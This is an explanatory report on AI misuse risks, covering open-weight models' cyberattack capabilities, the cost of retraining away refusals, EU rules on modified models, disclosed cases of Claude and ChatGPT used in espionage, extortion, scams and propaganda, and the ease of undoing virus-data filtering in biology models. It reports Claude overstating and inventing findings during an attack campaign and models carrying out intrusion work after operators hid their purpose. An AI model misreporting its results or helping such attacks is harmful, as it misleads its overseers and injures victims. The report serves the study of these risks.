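The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like the best hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models across a wider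 range of abilities.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

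OpenAI used different simulated networks in 2025, so its scores of zero do not show exactly how much open-weight models have improved. The network in the 2026 test also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given access to the network. The 2025 study's reassuring conclusion about gpt-oss should not be applied to these models.

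Refusals did little to limit the newer models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused to develop working attacks on software flaws when the request was presented as a technical task. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so these results are a minimum for what a modified copy would do. None of these evaluations repeated OpenAI's attempt to retrain a model for maximum harm, and such retraining might add more to a model that already handles long tasks well.

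### The price of retraining and of building

The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to its model card. The cost of that computing depends on the price of an hour on one chip:

cost of the training run = 2.1 million × price per chip-hour

The table compares this with budgets of $1 million and $5 million, both within the study's seven figures. The hourly prices are illustrative.

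| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the training run | Share of the run that $1 million buys | Share that $5 million buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | $4.2 million | 24% | 119% |
| $3 | $6.3 million | 16% | 79% |
| $4 | $8.4 million | 12% | 60% |

The attacker's assumed budget is not much less than the computing cost of building gpt-oss-120b. At $2 an hour, $5 million would more than cover the whole run. At any of these prices, $1 million would roughly cover the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which needed a little over a tenth as much computing. Wallace and colleagues assume that their attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b, but the price of the final run would not stop an attacker with a budget in the upper part of the range.

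The work before and after that run accounts for the larger savings. OpenAI had to collect and filter trillions of words and word fragments of training text. It needed engineers who could keep thousands of chips working together, and it had already developed its training methods on earlier models such as o3. The 2.1 million hours don't include any failed experiments. They probably also exclude the later training in reasoning and tool use, since the figure appears in the model card's description of the first stage. Someone who downloads the weights gets all this for free, much as the AAF in 1943 could order P-47s from factories that were already running.

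An attacker still has to supply whatever is specific to the harmful task. The researchers note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. In cybersecurity, the further training produced almost no measurable gain. An attacker in August 2025 who wanted to break into networks might have done better to keep the money and wait a year for a stronger free model. AISI estimated that one long attempt by GLM-5.2 at a simulated network cost about $46 in computing.

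Removing refusals is at the other end of the scale. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models that:

training computation ∝ number of weights × amount of training data

A given model has a fixed number of weights, so the computation needed to retrain it is roughly proportional to the amount of data. By this rule, retraining gpt-oss-120b on a millionth as much data as its original training would take about two chip-hours and cost less than $10. Real costs would be higher, because people make failed attempts and some kinds of training require the model to generate many answers. Even a thousandfold increase would leave the cost far below the study's budget.

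Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing and expertise to run and retrain, which limits the work to well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else.

### The European Union's one-third threshold

Regulators also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says have "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers.

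The European Commission did not want every company that fine-tunes a model to take on these duties. Its guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of that, they use a simple test:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A new provider's duties to document the model and its data cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

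The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed limit would have treated people who modify large models differently from those who modify small ones. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025, but more to do so as companies spent more on retraining. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act. It has had the power to enforce the Act on these providers since 2 August 2026.

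A third of gpt-oss-120b's training run is 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour or $2.8 million at $4, assuming an hour of retraining involves as much computation as an hour of the original run. OpenAI's imagined attacker could therefore fall above or below this threshold. Someone who only removed refusals would be hundreds or thousands of times below it, even though that change produced the largest increase in the biology results.

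The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, and a criminal would be unlikely to notify the Commission anyway. It is a more reasonable way to decide which businesses have changed a model enough to need their own paperwork.

### Added risk and absolute risk

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology. This argument is about marginal risk, which is how much risk a release adds given what people can already use. Absolute risk is the total danger, whoever is responsible for it.

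Added risk is the natural measure of what a developer achieves by withholding a model. If an attacker can download an equally good model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents very little harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase should be expressed as a number of extra harms rather than a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than the same rise in shark attack deaths.

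Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them during the work. With these models included, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer in those weeks.

Nobody can recall open weights, so each release permanently raises the level against which developers judge the next one. Suppose each new model increases the risk by 10 per cent over the models before it, and everyone considers 10 per cent acceptable. After *n* releases:

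total risk = original risk × 1.1ⁿ

After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, although every release passed the test. The Fw 190 similarly grew heavier one piece of equipment at a time.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing each open-weight release with previous ones is a slippery slope and bad policy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected across the industry. Wallace and colleagues accept that this criticism applies to their own work, and say developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of small steps leads to High capability or beyond.

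Competition makes the problem worse. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If developers may use each other's models as the baseline, the least cautious company sets the standard for the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google DeepMind's safety framework for letting the company justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors.

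The compounding argument does not prove that risk will keep rising. Defenders can also use open-weight models, and better security may offset some of the attackers' gains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much extra risk open-weight models pose compared with hosted ones. But a developer that looks only at the last few releases cannot tell whether defenders are falling behind.

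The framework by Tse and colleagues, from the research group Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, uses both measures. They would decide how thoroughly to test a model by comparing it with the best hosted models, but would suspend the release of any model that crossed a fixed "red line", whatever others had already published. They also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Combining the measures is sensible because the comparison shows whether holding back one model would help, while the fixed line limits how far risk can rise over a series of releases.

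Fixed lines are useful only if people outside the company can tell when a model has crossed one. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored developers on whether they had defined, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would tolerate, and every developer scored below 25 per cent.

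## Misuse of AI models through tools and instructions

In the cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed in 2025 and 2026, most attackers used hosted models and changed only the instructions and the software around the models.

### How a scaffold turns answers into actions

A scaffold is software that connects a model to other programs in a loop. It sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a next step, such as running a particular program. The scaffold runs the program, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or a person stops it. A model used this way is called an agent.

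The weights stay the same throughout:

next step = model(fixed weights, goal + record so far)

The scaffold can save the record and resume the work days later. It can also run many copies of the model at once, with one copy dividing the job among the others. Programmers use the same arrangement for ordinary work. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a scaffold for writing software, and attackers used it in both of the 2025 cases described below.

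Long tasks are difficult for agents because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the task has *n* steps:

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

An agent that completes each step 98 per cent of the time finishes a 50-step task only 36 per cent of the time. If the scaffold detects every failed step and has the model retry it once, the figure rises to 98 per cent. This assumes that the retry is independent of the first attempt, but gpt-oss tended to repeat its mistakes. It also assumes that the scaffold can detect failures, which is hard when the model reports success on a step that failed.

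A new scaffold is like new tactics for a fighter. The Bf 109 achieved little over London but did well against ships once its pilots attacked at low level. Tactics spread slowly because each pilot had to learn them, but a scaffold is software, so anyone who copies it immediately has most of the method.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude, its AI model, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

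The group built its scaffold mostly from open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, and focused its own development work on connecting these programs to the model. Claude's refusal training did not stop the campaign, because the operators hid its purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. In both cases, the operator spent roughly one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes of Claude's work. The human share of the whole campaign was larger, presumably because people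 also had to build the scaffold and plan the operation.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. So the operators had to check its results, much as the RAF should have checked its pilots' claims at Mortain.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its software for spotting such attacks. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data.

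### Extortion by one operator

A month before it detected the espionage campaign, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), this one operator may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The operator set the goals and gave Claude a file of preferred methods. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped break into networks and chose which data to take. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

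Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical evidence with other companies. The case shows how much one person could attempt, but Anthropic does not say how many victims paid or how often the attacks failed.

### Larger operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the hacking cases show how the work was divided.

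| Operators | Targets | Work done by the model | Work done by people | Reported results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran much of the phishing, rebuilt malware after security products detected it, sorted stolen data | Chose each target, refined the automated steps | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, including designs from drone companies |
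| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Nearly all the work in one theft | Set general goals, made the ransom demands | Data from about 200 customers of one software company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Looked for software flaws and collected documents, partly unattended | Directed the development and joined in the break-ins | Students' personal data, citizens' records from a government agency |
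| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including European parties and media | Reconnaissance, code review, help in writing an attack | Directed the whole campaign | Access to at least 14 organisations, 12 to 26 GB of data |

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. The company says less about the model's errors than it did in 2025, but some operators evidently expected errors. The activist compared findings from different models, and another group's scaffold retested each finding before adding it to a report.

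The cases support the claim that a few people can now do work that used to need a team. Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers is stronger than the cases support. Several of the operators already had relevant skills, so the cases are weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do. One of the Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reports linking the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group.

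More autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The operators mostly used stolen passwords, known flaws and deceptive emails, and no operation depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The model let them use these methods faster and against more organisations.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a case in which AI probably contributed something new. Criminals planned to attack many organisations through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. The flaw let them bypass the second step of a login if they had a valid password. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, but does not think it was Google's own model, Gemini. Part of the evidence was an invented severity score for the flaw in the attack program. Google warned the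 maker and may have prevented the attack. Google inferred the use of AI from the finished program, so the model's share of the work is unknown.

In February, Google had not seen state-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI. It has probably revised that assessment, since the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states in its title that agentic threat activity "crosses a significant threshold".

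### Scams and propaganda

Fraud takes less technical skill than hacking but more contact with people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency. A chatbot posed as the agency's receptionist and passed the men on to human staff, who used ChatGPT to translate and write messages pressing them for payments.

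OpenAI banned the accounts. It thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but that estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify. It also thinks targeted advertising was a key reason the scam reached its victims. The scammers still had to pay for the advertisements, employ staff and collect the money.

The same limit is clearer in propaganda. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found that most of the articles it identified attracted little visible interest, and it removed the account before the network had built a real audience. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached far more people because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Anthropic began investigating that operation after a tip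 from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

Two Chinese campaigns had even less success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write comments and make cartoons about American tariffs and the effect of data centres on electricity prices. People chose the themes and ran the social media accounts, while ChatGPT produced the text and images and helped with routine office work. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and found that most of the posts received little or no response.

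A model's refusal did not always end an operation. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the Chinese operators apparently went ahead without it. According to OpenAI, their wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It also used Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI could not see or stop what they did.

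### Criminal chatbots and the models behind them

Criminals also buy and sell chatbots marketed as built for crime. One, Xanthorox, was advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI that could write malware and fraudulent messages. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that it was actually a set of open-source programs connected to several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified.

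Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Xanthorox as one of several such services and says that criminals struggle to develop their own models. However, it examines only Xanthorox in detail, and Google was well placed to find a service that used Gemini. A chatbot running on an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer would not have appeared in Google's records.

Such a chatbot would probably still be a conversion, since criminals have no obvious advantage over AI companies in building models. Most criminal chatbots could therefore plausibly be general models under another name, but one well-documented case is not enough to establish how many are.

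Customers cannot easily tell what they are buying. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers.

### The cost of an attack

The main saving from a scaffold is in labour. If the model does part of a job that people would otherwise have done:

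work completed per hour of human labour ∝ 1 ÷ share left to people

A model that does 80 per cent of the work lets each person complete five times as much, and one that does 90 per cent lets them complete ten times as much. These are upper estimates for the 2025 espionage campaign, because some of Claude's work was wrong and some was probably scanning that people would not have bothered to do by hand.

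The scaffold is also becoming easier to obtain. In 2025 the espionage group had to connect its tools to the model. By 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download frameworks that did much of the same work, and several of the groups it investigated used them. Some attackers also avoided paying for the model. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a hosted model at the account holder's expense.

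Lower costs make less promising targets worth attacking. An extortionist who cares only about money would make an attempt if:

chance of being paid × payment > cost of the attempt

AISI estimated that one long attempt by GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, an attacker who demands $75,000 breaks even if about one attempt in 1,600 leads to payment. Adding half an hour of human work at $100 an hour raises the required success rate to about one in 800. The calculation leaves out the cost of stolen passwords and money laundering, and the risk of prison, so the real required success rate is higher. But it explains why an attacker might send agents against thousands of organisations that would not have been worth a week of a skilled person's work.

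*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups are increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. In the scams and propaganda campaigns, the model made writing easier, but finding an audience was often the harder problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups it had banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Air forces began with fighter-bombers in the same way, by adding bombs to squadrons that already had pilots, mechanics and airfields.

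### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Between February 2024, when it began publishing these accounts, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Nobody knows how many it missed, and those may have been run by more careful people and been more successful. An agent that works around the clock leaves more evidence than a person who asks a few questions, so highly automated misuse is probably overrepresented among the known cases. Anthropic says that its cases are notable examples and "aren't typical misuse". Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that attackers most often use AI as other people do, for research and for fixing problems.

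Anthropic and OpenAI are also reporting on their own products, and they benefit if readers believe that their models are powerful and their security teams are effective. OpenAI had a further interest in exposing the Chinese campaigns, because one of them criticised data centres and a related network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims.

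That complaint is mostly fair, although outsiders have supported some of the details. Microsoft separately described how the Russian group attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead for another investigation of Cambodian scammers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The companies also published findings that make their models look less impressive, such as Claude's invented results and the propaganda that almost nobody read.

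The success rates cannot show whether models improved between the two campaigns, because the targets differed. The activist broke into 14 of 42 targets, and the espionage group broke into a handful of 30. But the activist's targets included small political websites, which are usually easier to break into than the large companies and government agencies that the espionage group attacked.

They also don't show how much of the success was due to AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, wider and deeper the model made each attack, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers who worked without one. A capable activist might have got into some of the same 14 organisations in a month without AI.

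## Specialised AI models and the physical work that follows a design

Fraud, propaganda and hacking mostly require text and code, which general-purpose models can produce. Designing a new molecule, protein or virus requires predicting how a structure will behave, and a model trained mainly on human writing has little basis for such predictions. Scientists build specialised models for this work, much as air forces kept heavy bombers for targets that no fighter could attack.

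Few crimes need such a design. Someone who wanted to use an existing poison or disease would have to obtain it but would not need AI to invent it, so specialised models matter mainly for new or altered threats.

### How these models differ from language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about 20 common kinds, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit. Scientists can write either as a string of letters. A protein or genome model learns to predict letters in these strings, much as a language model learns to predict words. The trained model can estimate how plausible a new sequence is, which helps predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. Some models can also write new sequences. Others predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, or learn from the measured properties of known chemicals and propose new chemicals.

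The largest of these models rival language models in scale. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the genome model Evo 2 learned from more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and RNA. The non-profit institute developed the model with the chip maker Nvidia and several universities, and anyone can download its weights.

Most specialised models are far smaller than general-purpose ones. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, while the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. A small model is easy to copy and takes little compute to retrain.

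A specialised model is also harder to use than a language model, which can explain its answer and often interpret a badly worded question. A protein model returns a sequence or a number, and the user has to prepare the input correctly and judge whether the result makes biological sense. To compare AI with human experts in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) looked for people who could program and had a doctorate or at least five years' equivalent experience.

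Companies that build specialised models may have little capacity to think about misuse. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that smaller AI companies said harmful uses were rarely a top priority and that they felt far less equipped than the major companies to deal with them.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

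Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, discovered by experiment how close its own software was to a harmful use. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to talk about how criminals or governments might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its researchers later wrote that they had never thought about this before.

Their software proposed molecules and scored them, and it normally gave a lower score to any molecule that was likely to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers reversed this penalty so that toxicity raised a molecule's score. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software then proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. Scientific American's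 *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac.

The conversion took almost no extra work because the company had already done the difficult part for a good purpose. Software that steers drug designers away from poisons has to be able to recognise them. A developer might filter hazardous text out of a language model's training data, but removing this software's ability to recognise poisons would make it worse at finding safe drugs.

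The experiment is much weaker evidence about weapons, because the toxicity figures for the new molecules were predictions and the researchers made none of the molecules. They became uneasy and stopped before even narrowing down the list by computer. The known weapons in the output suggest the search was heading in the right direction, but the researchers had deliberately steered it towards molecules of that type. Nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them.

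Making and testing the molecules would take far longer than generating the list. At ten a day, a laboratory would need 11 years to get through 40,000. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that such programmes had repeatedly shown how ideas that look possible in theory can fail in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. Both could be right, since a government with chemists and laboratories could use a list that would be worthless to almost anyone else.

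The experiment is also weak evidence about chatbots, because the company converted one specialised model into another, and the people who did it had written the software and understood the chemistry.

### Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data

The developers of Evo 2 filtered its training data to exclude viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses, as intended. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing data, and several groups of researchers have measured how much of the lost performance this restores.

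Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained a smaller version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. They tested whether it could pick out mutations with a particular harmful effect in a virus it had not been trained on. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing. The retrained version scored 0.59, while a purpose-built tool scored 0.8.

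Retraining therefore raised the model's score only about 30 per cent of the way from guessing to the level of the purpose-built tool. The researchers had limited computing power and had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could process, which may have lowered the score. Even so, someone who cared only about that task would have done better with the existing tool than with a converted Evo 2.

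Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that less than an hour of retraining on one Nvidia H100 chip reversed the exclusion. Evo 2 then predicted the sequences of the excluded type of virus about as well as some of the harmless DNA in its original training data. The developers had used more than 2,000 such chips for several months. At $4 per chip-hour, three months of that would cost about $17 million, compared with less than $4 for the retraining, though Wei and colleagues retrained one of the smaller versions of the model.

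Wei and colleagues also found that some of the information had been in the original model all along. Its internal values held clues about the effects of mutations in viruses, presumably learned from other organisms. But its predictions of those effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory measurements, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation (0.2²). They judged the model too modest and unreliable to be misused easily.

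Neither group had a version of Evo 2 that had been trained on the excluded viruses, so they could not tell how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training protein models in pairs, one with data on viral proteins and one without, and testing how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. The table shows how much the correlation between predictions and laboratory results improved from the smallest model to the largest.

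| Proteins tested | Improvement with viral data | Improvement without viral data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering removed almost two-thirds of what the models would have gained on viruses and almost nothing elsewhere. This is close to the best result possible for a developer who wants a useful model that is poor at one dangerous subject.

But further training on the missing data undid the protection. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took at most 20 hours of H100 time, which the researchers price at $47 to $79. The retraining needed less than half a per cent as much data as the original training, so it would fall far below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

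Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a real obstacle for much larger models, because it rose with size. Their largest model had about 4.6 times as many weights as the next largest and needed three to six times as much computation to restore. But if the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model ten times as large would still cost less than $1,000. Their figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, although most protein data is public.

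All these studies measured predictions about viruses, and nobody has worked out how a better score translates into a greater ability to cause harm. The protein models were also relatively weak on viruses even without filtering. The exclusions are easy to undo, but doing so has so far produced only a mediocre research tool.

### General models as operators

A general-purpose model in a scaffold can run a specialised model as it would any other program. The user gets the predictions without learning to operate the specialised model, and the general model needs no retraining in biology. This kind of conversion differs from fine-tuning and is more like adding a bomb aimer to a fighter's crew.

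Cai and colleagues tested how well this works on a protein-design task that could have harmful uses. They split the task into one planning exercise and eight practical steps, and gave each AI model ten attempts at every part. Eleven human experts did three of the parts without AI help. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Part of the work | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
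| Planning the whole procedure | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design program | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The two best models matched or beat the experts at most of this, but they were much weaker at deciding what to design. On the step that required a strategy based on published biology, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.20, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.30, and several other models scored zero.

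Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight practical steps. It never failed on four of them, so multiplying its success rates on the other four gives the chance of getting every step right in one attempt:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

That is less than 3 per cent. Without the two steps that depended most on biological knowledge, each with a success rate of 0.3, the figure would be 30 per cent. The researchers gave the model the correct results of earlier steps when it needed them, which raises the figure, but the calculation also counts a nearly perfect answer as a failure, which lowers it.

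Seven of the 15 models tested refused every task. All seven were hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were newer than Claude Sonnet 4. Open-weight models generally did worse than the two leaders, partly because some often stopped before using any tools. When DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 continued, they ran the design program at least as well as the experts. A better scaffold might therefore remove much of their disadvantage.

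Developers have released much more capable models since these tests, so the gap in strategy has probably narrowed. But the scores came from comparisons with published results and from other computer predictions, and Cai and colleagues did not make any of the proteins.

### From a design to something that works

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute did build what their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, designed. The models wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and could help to treat infections that resist antibiotics. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that puts the number of designs at about 700,000, from which the researchers picked the most promising. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they succeeded in building 285, and 16 of those produced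 working viruses. Some killed bacteria better than the natural virus they were modelled on.

Specialists discarded more than 99.9 per cent of the candidate genomes, and about one in 18 of the genomes built from the rest worked. The designs also started from an existing virus that biologists know very well. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a blog post by eukaryote (2026), argues that the results were less novel than the publicity implied. It compares the model to one trained on many copies of a famous poem, which completes the opening lines with a slightly altered version. This criticism is about the model's inventiveness, but biosecurity specialists are worried because the viruses worked.

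Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in a commentary on the work that further training could partly get round the exclusion of dangerous viruses. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that they considered it an open question how easy that would be. Two months later, Maiwald and colleagues showed that it was easy for one family of protein models. For genome models, the evidence still points to a partial recovery.

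Once a model has produced a design, someone still has to get the materials, make it and test whether it works as predicted. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that building large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive even for professional researchers. Most people would also have to buy synthetic DNA or chemicals from a company, which might ask questions, although King's College London describes the checks on chemical orders as poor. The Stanford team could test its viruses safely on dishes of bacteria, but someone trying to make a weapon would have no such simple test and would need to keep the work secret.

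Each of these stages can fail, so roughly:

chance of causing harm = chance the design works × chance of making it × chance of using it successfully

The result can never be larger than the smallest term on the right, so someone who has a 5 per cent chance of making a design has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, even if the design is perfect.

### How much AI helps beginners

Two studies from February 2026 measured what AI adds for people without training, and their results look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to work on at a computer. Some had AI and others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they did better than experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often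 scored higher still on their own, so the beginners were not making full use of them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use leading AI models, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

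The difference of one person is meaningless, and the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results are more informative. People with AI got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them reached that stage. 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, one of the easier tasks, compared with 55 per cent of people without AI. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. A gain as large as the fourfold one in the computer study is therefore unlikely.

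The two results are compatible, because laboratory work requires more than correct answers. A beginner has to handle small quantities precisely, keep cultures free of contamination and recognise when cells look unhealthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because such skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also made mistakes about which materials to use, and a beginner could not easily spot these errors.

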